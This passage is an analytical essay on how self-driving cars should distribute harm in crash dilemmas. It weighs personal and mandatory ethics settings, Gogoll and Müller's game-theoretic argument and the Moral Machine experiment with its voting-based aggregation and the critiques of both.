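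## Should owners choose, or should one rule bind all cars?

Each owner could choose the accident algorithm for their own car, an arrangement known as a *personal ethics setting* (PES). Or the state could impose one rule for distributing harm on every car, a *mandatory ethics setting* (MES). Gogoll and Müller argued for a mandatory setting in 2017. They think that even people who care only about their own survival have reason to want one.

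### The case for letting owners choose

Thoughtful people disagree about what the car should do in the truck case, and more discussion may not lead them to agree. Liberal societies often let individuals decide such questions for themselves, as they do with religion. In *Autonomous cars*, a slide presentation of Gogoll and Müller's paper, Pan (2022) summarises the case for a PES in similar terms: it respects people's autonomy, and neither governments nor carmakers have the moral authority to answer the question for everyone.

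*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes an argument for owner choice from Jason Millar, who writes on the ethics of engineering. Millar sees some technologies as "moral proxies", which carry out moral choices on a person's behalf. A car that protects or sacrifices its owner is acting as that owner's proxy, so he wants designers to build in options and leave the choice to the user.

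Millar borrows norms from medicine, where doctors need a patient's consent. Gogoll and Müller doubt that these norms suit cars. One reason to agree with them is that a patient who refuses an operation mostly risks her own life, while an owner who tells the car to protect the people inside it puts strangers at risk without their consent.

Personal settings might be popular, though. Lin (2014), in *Here's a Terrible Idea*, cites a survey in which 44 per cent of respondents wanted a personalised setting and 12 per cent wanted the manufacturer to decide. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, a survey in Britain and Japan, found that fewer people would buy a car with any given mandated setting than would buy a driverless car when the question did not specify a setting. The researchers suggest that personal settings could therefore put more driverless cars on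 the road and save more lives, at least at first. But people who were asked the unspecified question may not have been thinking about crashes, so their willingness to buy may not show that they want to choose a setting.

### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, who work on law and computing at the University of Bologna, turned the idea into an "ethical knob" that a passenger could set before each trip. It has three positions. In altruistic mode the car sacrifices its passengers to save others, in egoistic mode it does the reverse, and in impartial mode it minimises deaths. A parent could turn the knob towards egoistic with a child on board and turn it back afterwards.

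For cases where the outcomes are uncertain, they replace the three positions with a continuous scale. The passenger gives their own life a weight $x$ between 0 and 1, which leaves $1-x$ for a third party. If swerving would kill the passenger with probability $p_{\text{swerve}}$, and staying on course would kill the third party with probability $p_{\text{stay}}$, the car swerves when

$$x\,p_{\text{swerve}} < (1-x)\,p_{\text{stay}}$$

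In their example $x$ is 0.6, so the passenger values their own life one and a half times as much as a stranger's. Suppose swerving has a 0.5 chance of killing the passenger and staying on course has a 0.9 chance of killing the stranger. The passenger's weighted risk is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and the stranger's is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the stranger's chance of dying is 0.7, their weighted risk falls to 0.28 and the car stays on course. An impartial car would swerve in both cases, because the stranger is more likely to die than the passenger.

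Much of the case for the knob is legal. Many legal systems have a defence of necessity for people who harm others to escape a serious danger they didn't cause. This defence may protect a driver who saves herself, but it may not protect a programmer who was never in danger. Contissa and colleagues think that a passenger who sets the knob could use the defence, because their own life is at stake. When only third parties are in danger, the knob has no effect and the car minimises deaths.

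Contissa and colleagues also see a problem with the egoistic end of the scale. Suppose a passenger values their own life 99 times as much as a stranger's. Swerving would carry a 2 per cent risk of death for the passenger, and staying on course would certainly kill the stranger. The car stays on course, as it would at any ratio above 50. Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for such settings and want lawmakers or courts to decide how much selfishness is acceptable. Higher premiums seem a poor deterrent, because the surcharge would be small if dilemmas are rare, and a large surcharge would let wealthier people buy priority over everyone else.

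*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) offers a more moderate setting. Under one of its "moral profiles", the risk-averse altruist, the car favours other road users as long as its passenger faces no severe risk. For example, a passenger might accept a broken wrist, but not a broken neck, to spare a cyclist.

### Lin's objections

Lin considers adjustable ethics a terrible idea, pointing out that it may shift all responsibility for hard choices from manufacturers to users. Manufacturers might still not avoid blame, since they chose which settings to offer. Contissa and colleagues accept this point, and would hold the manufacturer liable along with the passenger if the knob allowed an illegal choice.

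Some owners might also choose settings based on racist or otherwise unacceptable views. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, reports this as Lin's main reason for rejecting the idea of letting owners choose. It is a good reason to limit which settings owners are offered, but the knob has no setting for race, and a passenger can't use it to choose between two strangers.

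Lin's own preferences show why someone might want a choice. Quoted in Stanford CIS's *Should a Driverless Car Decide Who Lives or Dies?*, he says he wouldn't want his car to trade his life "just to save one or two others", but that putting his life first no matter how many others would die "seems plain wrong". Neither a harm-minimising car, which would sacrifice him to save two people, nor a passenger-protecting car, which wouldn't sacrifice him even to save a hundred, fits these preferences. A knob could give him what he wants if he set it to weight his life at, say, three times a stranger's. Lin would still prefer common standards, and he asks the industry to develop them, with regulators stepping in if it can't or won't.

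### Gogoll and Müller's game

Gogoll and Müller's objection to personal settings would apply even if nobody chose a hateful one. Three people are travelling in two cars, one alone and two together. The cars get into a dilemma in which everyone in one car must die, and each car's software is equally likely to be the one that decides which.

If each car protects its own occupants, one person dies when the fuller car decides and two die when the other car does. The expected number of deaths is

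$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2=1.5$$

If both cars minimise harm, only the person travelling alone dies, whichever car decides. Each person is equally likely to be in any of the three seats, so each person's chance of dying is 1/3 under a harm-minimising mandate, compared with 1/2 under selfish settings.

We can extend the example with a calculation of our own, to see what happens when one person's setting differs from everyone else's.

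| Your setting | The other two minimise harm | The other two are selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise harm | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Selfish | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Suppose you are the only selfish rider. Two-thirds of the time you share a car, and you are safe because either car would spare the pair. The other third of the time you are alone and die only if the other car decides, so your risk is 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6. If you are instead the only rider who minimises harm, you always die when you are alone. When you share a car, you die if the selfish lone rider's car decides, which happens half the time. Your risk is then 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2), or 2/3.

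Whatever the others do, the selfish setting lowers your own risk by 1/6 and raises the risk of each of the other two by 1/6. So everyone has a reason to choose it, and when everyone does, each person's risk is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

Pan's slides illustrate this reasoning with a road user called Johanna. Even if she believes that everyone else has chosen to minimise harm, she has a strong reason to privately set her own car to put her life first. Anyone who began with a more generous setting would come to feel exploited and change it. Many people wouldn't choose a generous setting to begin with. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, cites a poll reported by Millar in which 64 per cent of participants said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves.

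Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state has to step in, most simply through an industry standard that binds manufacturers. They sum up the standard in a maxim that Bracanović quotes, "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" They don't expect carmakers to agree on it by themselves, because the companies are spread around the world and customers might not like the result. In response to the surveys in which people resisted a mandate, they argue that it would be in those people's own interest.

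### People who usually ride alone

The game gives everyone the same chance of being in each seat, which isn't how people travel. In this dilemma, someone who always rides alone has a 1/2 chance of dying if settings are selfish and is certain to die under the mandate. For someone who always shares a car, the mandate lowers the chance of dying from 1/2 to zero.

One car's occupants always die, so the lone rider's chance of death and the pair's must add up to 1. Under selfish settings each chance is 1/2, and any rule that lowers one raises the other. No mandate would make everyone better off, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma once people know which seat they will be in.

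Real travellers fall between these extremes. Suppose that three-quarters of cars carry one person and the rest carry two, that cars meet at random, and that a coin toss settles any dilemma between equally full cars. Selfish settings then give everyone a 50 per cent chance of dying in a dilemma. The mandate lowers that chance to 42.5 per cent for a person who rides alone on 60 per cent of trips, the average under these assumptions, but raises it to 62.5 per cent for a person who always rides alone. Anyone who rides alone on more than three-quarters of their trips does worse under the mandate.

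So the mandate is good for the average traveller but bad for a widower who lives alone or a commuter with no passengers. Gogoll and Müller wondered whether it would encourage people to share cars, and would welcome that effect. They also considered that people might pay someone to ride along for protection, but thought this highly unlikely to matter.

They could follow Harsanyi and reply that we should choose the rule without knowing how often we will ride alone. That is a reasonable moral demand, but it gives up their argument's distinctive claim that actual people would benefit. Nyholm objects more generally that a moral argument shouldn't begin by setting moral values aside and asking what serves our interests, because after a crash people will want to know which moral value or principle justified what the car did. Telling a victim's family that the rule gave him better odds might be some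 answer, but it would be false if he always travelled alone.

### Pedestrians have no setting to change

A pedestrian has no car to program, so she can neither cooperate nor defect. An owner who gives up priority over her gets nothing from her in return, and benefits only when he is on foot. Suppose a car with one passenger must either hit two pedestrians or crash into a wall. Both pedestrians die if the car is programmed to put its passenger first, whereas the passenger dies under the mandate.

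This strengthens the case for regulation in one respect, because regulation no longer has to be good for everybody. We limit a factory's pollution because the people downwind have no say in what the factory does, not because the limit benefits the owner. Pedestrians likewise have no say in what other people's cars do.

But Gogoll and Müller's mandate puts two passengers ahead of a lone pedestrian, just as a selfish setting does, so someone who mostly walks would prefer a rule that cars never swerve into pedestrians. In Stanford CIS's *Automated cars and AI*, Lin suggests a principle that favours people on foot, saying that whoever introduces a new risk, such as a robot car, should perhaps bear the brunt of it. He also says that putting a cyclist's safety first wouldn't be unreasonable. Nyholm reports that Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White similarly criticise Gogoll and Müller for overlooking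 the difference between people who are more and less involved in a risky traffic situation.

Gogoll and Müller leave open whether "all people affected" includes pedestrians or only people in vehicles. If it excludes pedestrians, the mandate could let cars kill any number of them to save one passenger, which hardly anyone would accept. If it includes them, the maxim needs more support than a game between cars can provide.

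### This mandate or some mandate?

In the game, harm minimisation is better than universal selfishness when seats are random, but so are other rules. The weighted lottery, in which the car picks one person at random and does what is best for that person, would give each of the three a 4/9 chance of dying. That is worse than the 1/3 chance under harm minimisation but better than the 1/2 chance under selfishness.

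The case for a mandate is more convincing when the outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the passenger in *The Ethical Knob* who values their own life 99 times as much as a stranger's encounters a stranger who is also riding alone with the same setting. Each is equally likely to be in the car that decides. With both knobs turned that far towards egoistic, the passenger in the other car dies, so each has a 50 per cent chance of death. If both cars were set to swerve instead, the passenger in the deciding car would face a 2 per cent risk and the other none, so each would face an average risk of 1 per cent.

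Here even people who always ride alone gain enormously from a common rule, but the rule doesn't have to be impartial. A law that let people value their own lives up to ten times as much as a stranger's would still make both cars swerve and bring the full benefit. So nearly everyone has a self-interested reason to support a limit on selfishness, but only some people have such a reason to support strict harm minimisation.

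Any rule for self-driving cars will also leave out human drivers for as long as they share the road, so a mandate that would be fair if every car obeyed it might not be fair to the first people it applied to. If the other two people in Gogoll and Müller's game are drivers who always save themselves, the one whose car minimises harm has a 2/3 chance of dying. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) argues that companies programming cars for conflicts with human-driven vehicles should distribute risk fairly as well as reduce deaths and injuries.

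### Cars with no ethics setting

The Croatian philosopher Tomislav Bracanović rejects both kinds of setting. He wants cars to have *no ethics settings* (NES), meaning no programmed rules for choosing one human life over another.

Bracanović objects to personal settings because most people would choose selfish ones, and so use strangers merely as a means to their own survival. He objects to a mandate because the state would take a life-or-death decision away from the individual and would also use the people it sacrificed. He doesn't think it matters that a machine carries out the choice. He imagines a committee of ethics experts who could freeze time before each crash and decide whom to save. The experts too would treat the victims merely as means if they didn't consult them. He also thinks a referendum wouldn't help, because a majority can be wrong.

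These arguments resemble those of Germany's ethics commission. Kirchmair (2023) writes in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* that the commission's 2017 report paved the way for the country's 2021 law on autonomous driving. Bracanović goes further, arguing that utilitarians too should reject a mandate. Most utilitarians oppose killing a healthy hospital visitor to save five patients with his organs, because people would become afraid of hospitals. He thinks a harm-minimising mandate would cause similar terror, since it would sacrifice people who happened to cross the wrong street at the wrong moment. The fear would be more widespread, because nearly everyone uses the roads.

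The comparison overlooks that the hospital visitor was in no danger until the surgeons arrived, whereas people on the road already fear being hit by a car, or have reason to. Bracanović expects supporters of a mandate to say that it makes everyone safer. He answers that a lottery for organ donors could be defended the same way and would still terrify people. It might, but he says that his aim is conceptual and that he isn't trying to settle the psychological question. Without evidence about how people would react, a utilitarian has little reason to accept his conclusion.

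He concedes that a mandate would save the most lives, and ranks NES second, ahead of selfish personal settings. But NES may not save more lives than selfish settings. In the three-person game, if neither car has a rule and chance determines who dies, the expected number of deaths is 1.5, the same as with selfish settings. NES does better when one passenger faces several pedestrians, and worse when several passengers face one pedestrian.

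Bracanović holds this position even if it means many preventable deaths. He supposes that cars without ethics settings would prevent 80 per cent of traffic deaths and that settings would prevent the other 20 per cent, and he still prefers to do without them. In the United States, which has about 40,000 road deaths a year, that would mean about 8,000 preventable deaths annually. The real number is surely far smaller if dilemmas are as rare as engineers believe, which makes his conclusion easier to accept than his example suggests. But if cars without a setting simply brake and hold their lane, they still all follow one rule, even though it doesn't rank the people in front of them.

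### A default that owners can change

Formosa (2022), in *Autonomous vehicles and ethical settings*, argues for a compromise in which the law requires a default setting but users keep limited control over it. The proposal draws on research into choice architecture, or how the presentation of options affects what people choose. Nyholm also raises the possibility of a middle ground, where all cars must stay within general boundaries but people have some freedom to be more altruistic than others. He adds that it might be easier to hold people responsible for the outcome if they had made a choice.

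Gogoll and Müller's game suggests that a default could keep much of the benefit of a mandate. If a share $s$ of people switch to a selfish setting, the expected number of deaths is $1+s/2$. If one person in five switches, that is 1.1, compared with 1 under a mandate and 1.5 if everyone is selfish. It is uncertain how many would switch. People often keep defaults when little seems to be at stake, but they might not keep one that could kill them.

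Letting people change the setting in other people's favour can put their passengers at risk. A car in altruistic mode with two people inside will kill both of them to save one person in another car. One more person dies than if the car had protected its occupants, and the second passenger may be a child who didn't choose the setting. An altruistic setting is easiest to defend when the person who chooses it is alone in the car. Limits on selfish settings would need to be stricter, because the harm always falls on someone else.

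### When riders own no car

The argument over personal settings assumes that the person in the car could control them, but a driverless taxi's passenger can't. Waymo's riders may not touch the vehicle controls, as *Can a passenger stop a self-driving car?* (2024) notes, and the company's support staff contact them if the taxi stops unexpectedly. The company would choose the ethics setting in such a car, unless it let riders use their own.

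The software researcher Dirk Riehle has proposed something like that, with passengers storing their moral values on a phone and holding it to a reader in the taxi when the ride begins. He fears that a taxi company may otherwise find a passenger's death financially easier to manage than a pedestrian's, the reverse of the usual worry that carmakers will favour their customers. The idea would cause problems when two strangers with different values shared a ride. It would also recreate the prisoner's dilemma, because every passenger would have the same reason as Johanna to bring a selfish setting.

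Unlike Johanna, a company with a whole fleet could own both cars in the three-person game. It would then lose customers whichever car decides, so it has a reason to program both to minimise deaths even if no law requires it. The conflict returns when rival companies own the cars, because each could attract passengers by promising to protect them. Even then, a handful of companies in one city could probably agree on a rule more easily than millions of owners could.

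Such an agreement doesn't help pedestrians unless the companies have some reason to consider them. Taxis therefore weaken Gogoll and Müller's argument for regulation, which concerned passengers, but not the argument about people outside the car. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) accepts that the law may fix a driverless car's ethics settings, but says the person legally responsible for the car should know what they are. The company would usually be responsible for a taxi, and there is no good reason to keep the settings from its passengers or from people crossing the street.

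Fortune's *Self driving cars the first potentially deadly robots* (2015) proposed that every company have a review board like those that oversee medical research, with members from the public, government, law and ethics as well as the company. Such a board could speak for cyclists and pedestrians before a company settled on a rule, but it would still need a way to decide when its members disagreed. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair think the public should decide. They write in their book that "we the people have to decide who to save and who to kill" (quoted in Hölzer, *Enter Technico*, 2025).

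## Should public preferences decide the rule?

Paulo and Kirchmair's demand that the people decide whom to save leaves open how the public would do it. In June 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened the Moral Machine website, which asked the public whom to save on a very large scale. Some of them later helped build a system that turns visitors' answers into decisions for a car.

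### How the Moral Machine works

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a website and the results it collected. Visitors see two possible outcomes of the same crash, click on the one they prefer and go on to the next crash. In one example, a self-driving car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy inside.

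A session has 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and the other 12 cover six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: women and men, young and old, fit and less fit, high and low social status, humans and pets, and larger and smaller groups. The software also randomises which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Each group has one to five characters from a cast of 20. This allows about 26 million dilemmas, so hardly anyone sees the same one twice.

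The published data contain 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories, about 17 each. These people chose to visit the site, so they are not a representative sample of their countries. Awad and colleagues think they resemble the tech-savvy people who are likely to use self-driving cars first. That makes their views useful for predicting early sales, but the cars will also affect pedestrians who would never visit such a site.

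Because the software varied so many features at random, the researchers could isolate the effect of each one by averaging over the others. For age, they calculated how much more often visitors spared young characters than old ones:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{old})$$

The result was 0.49. When a young group faces an old one, exactly one of them survives, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and visitors spared the young about 75 per cent of the time. If they had ignored age, the effect would have been 0. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, list all nine effects:

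| Visitors tended to favour | Over | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Pets | 0.58 |
| More lives | Fewer lives | 0.51 |
| The young | The elderly | 0.49 |
| People crossing legally | People crossing illegally | 0.35 |
| Higher social status | Lower social status | 0.35 |
| The fit | The less fit | 0.16 |
| Women | Men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians | Passengers | 0.10 |
| Staying on course | Swerving | 0.06 |

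These averages don't separate how many people hold a preference from how consistently they act on it. An effect of 0.49 could mean that the public is divided, with three-quarters of visitors always sparing the young, or that nearly everyone is open to exceptions and spares the young three-quarters of the time. A government would want to know which is true before writing a rule.

### Differences between countries

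About 490,000 visitors answered optional questions about their age, sex, income, education, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed any of the nine preferences. For example, men also favoured sparing women, though less strongly than women did.

Preferences differed more between countries. Awad and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to group the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their preferences were. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French ties. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. All three clusters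 had a similar mild preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers.

Some of the differences follow social conditions. Visitors from countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more. Those from countries with stronger legal institutions were less inclined to spare people who crossed illegally. Awad and colleagues see such correlations as a sign that the data are reliable, and the correlations make it unlikely that people were clicking at random. But they also weaken the case for following the visitors' preferences. If living with inequality teaches people to value the rich more, a car that acted on those preferences would add to the unfairness.

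Hölzer asks whether companies would have to build a different version of the car for each culture. He also notes that too few people from African countries took part for a distinct African cluster to emerge, so a company relying on this evidence wouldn't know what to build for much of the continent.

### Predicting how people would vote

A car in an emergency will often face a combination of people and manoeuvres that no one has voted on. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) presents a system that predicts how people would vote in such cases, using 18,254,285 comparisons that 1,303,778 people had made on the Moral Machine.

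The system first learns a set of weights $\beta$ for each voter. The weights say how much that person cares about features of an outcome, such as the number of victims and their ages. If $x_a$ and $x_b$ list the features of two outcomes, the model puts the probability that the voter prefers $a$ at

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\big(\beta \cdot (x_a - x_b)\big)$$

The function $\Phi$ turns a difference in score into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50 per cent, and a difference of 1 gives about 84 per cent. Developers of language models do something similar when they train a model on people's choices between pairs of answers.

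The system then averages everyone's weights into a single model of society. The car would use this model to score the available outcomes and choose the highest-scoring one, but only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law didn't settle what to do.

Noothigattu and colleagues use a theorem to justify calling this voting, even though the car just picks the outcome with the highest score. Different voting rules often produce different winners, so an engineer would normally have to choose one rule and defend it. With this kind of model, however, the highest-scoring outcome wins, or at least ties for first place, under many common rules. These include plurality, which counts first choices, and the Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking. The car can therefore choose that outcome without simulating an election.

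The theorem applies only after the averaging, and the averaging is more questionable. Suppose two voters each favour saving two jaywalkers over one law-abiding pedestrian by 1 point, and a third favours the law-abiding pedestrian by 3 points. The average favours the law-abiding pedestrian by a third of a point, although two of the three voters disagree. In this model, people get large weights by answering consistently, so someone who never hesitates can outweigh several people who find the cases difficult. It's hard to see why hesitation should reduce people's influence, as it may come from thinking about the question more carefully.

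Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine what averaging does to minorities. They imagine two groups, each in complete internal agreement. Even if everyone answers honestly, the minority's share of wins in disputed cases is smaller than its share of the population, and it shrinks further as the groups disagree more. By their formula, a minority of 30 per cent wins about 26 per cent of disputes if the groups agree on half of all cases, but only about 13 per cent if they agree on one case in six.

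This minority would do worse under an ordinary majority vote on each case, because it would always lose. But the advantage of averaging depends on people reporting their preferences honestly. If both groups misreport to pull the average their way, Feffer and colleagues find that the majority wins every dispute whenever the contest has a stable outcome. They discuss letting one randomly chosen person's preferences decide, which gives nobody a reason to lie and gives each group its fair share of wins. However, the person chosen would occasionally be someone who thinks cars should aim for the homeless.

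*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) uses the same data to learn one model per country, then uses the models as voters in a series of decisions. Proportional voting rules aim to let a group that keeps losing win some of the time. This is a sensible way to allocate a city's budget over several years, but it is much harder to defend to the family of someone who died because another group was due a win.

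### Taking account of the public and obeying it

Awad and colleagues argue that public preferences matter because self-driving cars can save lives only if people buy them and tolerate them on the road. If ethicists agreed on a rule that the public rejected, people would keep using ordinary cars and the ethicists' work would be "useless". They conclude that manufacturers and policymakers should be, "if not responsive, at least cognizant" of what people in each country prefer.

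A government can be aware of a preference without acting on it. Awad and colleagues, for example, say that a government that gives children no special status should be ready to explain why, and should expect a strong backlash when a car sacrifices a child. They don't say that cars must put children first. The project's page, *Moral Machine*, similarly presents the research as a way to help manufacturers and regulators understand what might undermine trust in driverless cars.

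This is a good argument for finding out what people think, but a weaker one for doing what they want, because it depends on how they would react if they didn't get it. The Moral Machine did not measure whether visitors would refuse to ride in a car that ignored age. Someone could choose to spare the young every time and still be happy with such a car. Like the earlier surveys about buying cars, the site measured preferences before people had experience of the product. At most, the argument justifies a public veto over rules people would find intolerable.

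The voting system gives the public much more power than that, because averaged preferences decide whatever the law leaves open. Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan worked on both projects, which may be why critics often treat them as a single proposal. Noothigattu and colleagues defend the stronger position by saying that ethicists have argued for centuries without agreeing on principles, so an approximation that society accepts is the best we can get. They also quote an earlier suggestion that individual moral mistakes will cancel out when many people's judgments are combined. That works for mistakes that point in different directions, but not for a prejudice that most people share.

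### When people can choose equal treatment

The Moral Machine doesn't let people choose to treat both groups the same. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray suspected that this explained many of its results. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), they asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed, with a separate question for each feature. About half had to favour one group, while the others could also choose to treat the two groups' lives equally.

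A second study, with 843 Americans, reworded the equal option to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. The table combines Bigman and Gray's figures with those of Paulo and colleagues.

| Question | Forced choice | Equal treatment offered | Equal option reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 96.1% save children | 77.3% equal, 22.2% children | 61.1% equal, 38.8% the young |
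| Gender | 87.7% save women | 97.9% equal | 92.6% equal |
| Number | 99.6% save more people | 39.7% equal, 60.0% more people | 17.9% equal, 81.6% more people |

In a third study, 89.9 per cent of 993 Americans preferred to allow on the road a car that considered only factors such as the number of people at risk, rather than one that also considered age, gender and status. Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if the site made visitors choose between black and white people. The totals might show a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars.

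In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues point out that the first two options in the original question used the word "kill" and the equal option didn't. It would be just as accurate to describe equal treatment as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds far less attractive. The rewording alone reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

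They also had their own data from sliders that visitors could set after finishing a session. There was one slider for each of the nine features, and the midpoint meant equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the preferences for humans, for more lives, for the young and for people crossing legally remained strong. For gender and fitness, the most common position was equal treatment. Visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas, but on the sliders they wanted to treat people of all statuses the same.

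The sliders also have a weakness, because they started near the position that each visitor's earlier choices implied. Paulo and colleagues suggest that people may have left them there to avoid contradicting themselves. They add that "equal" is ambiguous. It could mean ignoring personal features or choosing at random, which would kill the larger group half the time. That ambiguity may explain why so many people chose equality when the question was about numbers.

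The two teams disagree less than their exchange suggests. Both sets of results support saving more people and ignoring gender, fitness and status. Both also show some support for sparing people who obey the law. In the second study, 53.1 per cent of participants wanted to spare them even when they could choose to treat everyone equally. The teams disagree mainly about age, where the answer seems to depend on how researchers ask the question.

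The preference for saving higher-status people is a serious problem for the voting system, because the system learns from people's choices. Unless someone removed social status from the data, the car would learn to favour executives over homeless people, and the voters themselves would object.

### Decisions from the driver's seat

Some researchers have used virtual reality because it is closer to driving than clicking on a drawing is. In *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018) put people alone in a simulated car that moved at a constant speed. Obstacles appeared in both lanes, and the driver had four seconds to change lanes or stay put. The screen went black just before the collision. The analysis covers 189 people with an average age of 24, most of them tested at a German university.

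The drivers were surprisingly willing to sacrifice themselves to save others. They took the victims' ages into account, although they could have avoided choosing by staying in their lane. They were also willing to swerve onto a pavement if that saved more lives, which goes against Lawlor's principle that people on pavements are entitled to be safe from cars.

An earlier driving experiment by Sütfeld and colleagues used the same kind of simulation. Bergmann and colleagues report that, in additional data from that work, what drivers did correlated strongly with what observers found acceptable. This is some evidence that people's judgements about crashes don't come only from viewing them at a distance.

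Still, drivers in a simulator face no real danger when they choose to sacrifice themselves. Simulators also test split-second reactions, whereas people program a car in advance, as Nyholm and Smids stressed. A survey gives people more time to think, so it may be better suited to decisions of that kind.

### Can the majority be wrong?

The philosopher John Harris, who objected to cars that target particular people, attacked the whole project in *The Immoral Machine* (2020). Paulo and colleagues set out his arguments and answer them.

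Harris thinks the Moral Machine ignores the law. In 1884 an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder after they killed and ate their cabin boy to save themselves and a third man. Harris concludes from this case that necessity can't justify killing an innocent road user either. More than a century later, English judges let surgeons separate conjoined twins even though the weaker twin would die, but only after a long and careful legal process. Harris thinks it is naive to replace such a process with a computer game like the Moral Machine.

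Paulo and colleagues reply, much as Nyholm and Smids did about trolley cases, that acting in an emergency differs from writing a rule in advance. Laws can change, and in a democracy the public's preferences are a normal reason to change them. This seems right, but it answers only half of the objection, because the judges in the twins' case heard evidence and gave reasons, while visitors to the Moral Machine did neither.

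Harris also compares the survey to finding out whether the world is flat by asking people what they would like the answer to be. Paulo and colleagues reply that this assumes a single moral truth for everyone, which many philosophers reject. Harris's comparison can be answered without that controversial claim. Even if there is one moral truth, the judgements of people who have thought about a question can be evidence of it, just as the accounts of several witnesses can be evidence of what happened in a street. But quick reactions to drawings, like those the survey collected, are poor evidence.

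Paulo and colleagues cite research that found no level of philosophical expertise at which the order and wording of cases stop influencing people's judgements. This counts against leaving the rule to philosophers' intuitions, but it doesn't make the public's intuitions more reliable, and it might be a reason to distrust both.

A stronger objection is that a popular rule could violate human rights. The European Convention on Human Rights protects everyone's right to life and forbids discrimination in how people enjoy it. If cars in one country always hit the old and cars in another always hit the young, both countries would be denying some people equal protection, however popular their rules were. A manufacturer could hardly defend itself in court with a survey, either. The UK Supreme Court has held that nobody can prove what a reasonable person would have done by calling ordinary people as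 witnesses, because the court must apply that standard itself.

Rights exist partly to protect people from majorities, so this objection seems decisive against following public preferences about age or status. Researchers can still study what the public thinks, and Awad and colleagues say that public preferences should not necessarily be the main arbiter of policy. The objection also leaves open whether a car may save the larger group, since one can count people without ranking them. Paulo and colleagues accept a similar limit. They would not treat a vote to save the elderly as public morality if 70 per cent of a country's voters were elderly.

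### Two professors and an engineer

Paulo and Kirchmair developed their position in a 2025 book, *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, much of which is a dialogue between two invented professors, Principia and Skeptico. Principia reasons from law and duty and thinks surveys trivialise the issues. Skeptico agrees that surveys shouldn't set policy by themselves but thinks they have some value. Hölzer, who reviewed the book in December 2025, largely accepts its case for using lay preferences but finds gaps in the method.

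The method comes from the philosophers Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane. Researchers first screen out preferences that reflect bias or badly designed questions. The better a policy fits both the remaining preferences and the moral theories philosophers take seriously, the more support it has. Paulo and Kirchmair add human rights as a tie-breaker.

Public preferences about age, for example, conflict. Visitors to the Moral Machine favoured the young, but 61.1 per cent of people in the reworded study preferred equal treatment. Ethical theories also disagree, since Kantian ethics forbids ranking people by age, while a utilitarian might favour the young for the years they have left. Human rights law prohibits age discrimination in most places, so the car should ignore age.

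Hölzer objects that the method seems to add up two kinds of support, when it should let theories and judgements correct each other. He also notes that a tie-breaker can exclude a policy without choosing among those that remain. A tie-breaker also seems to apply only when there is a tie. If the public and the leading theories all favoured the young, there would be no tie, and the right to equal treatment would never apply. The voting system handles this better, because its legal limits apply before anyone counts the votes.

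The book treats the preference for saving the larger group as perhaps its most important finding, and reports that 81.6 per cent held it when they could choose equality. Hölzer thinks the book swapped two numbers, and that 81.6 per cent chose equality and only 17.9 per cent chose to save more people. The book is probably right. Its figures imply that the new wording cut support for equality from 39.7 to 17.9 per cent, a fall of about 22 points, which fits the range that Awad and colleagues give. If Hölzer were right, support would have more than doubled, but Bigman and Gray name lawfulness as the only substantial change between the two studies.

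Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote the review as a doctoral student, makes his other, more damaging criticism through Technico, an engineer he adds to the dialogue. Technico points out that cars can't reliably detect age, gender or social status, and sometimes can't even tell how many people are in front of them. Cars may also treat people unequally without anyone intending it, because children are smaller and harder for sensors to detect. He wants policymakers to rely on studies of situations that a car could recognise.

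Most of the Moral Machine's questions would fail that test, because its characters were always what they appeared to be and always died if the car hit them. A more useful survey question would be how much extra risk a cyclist should bear to make a passenger safer, since overtaking a cyclist already involves that trade-off.

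## Sharing out risk in ordinary driving

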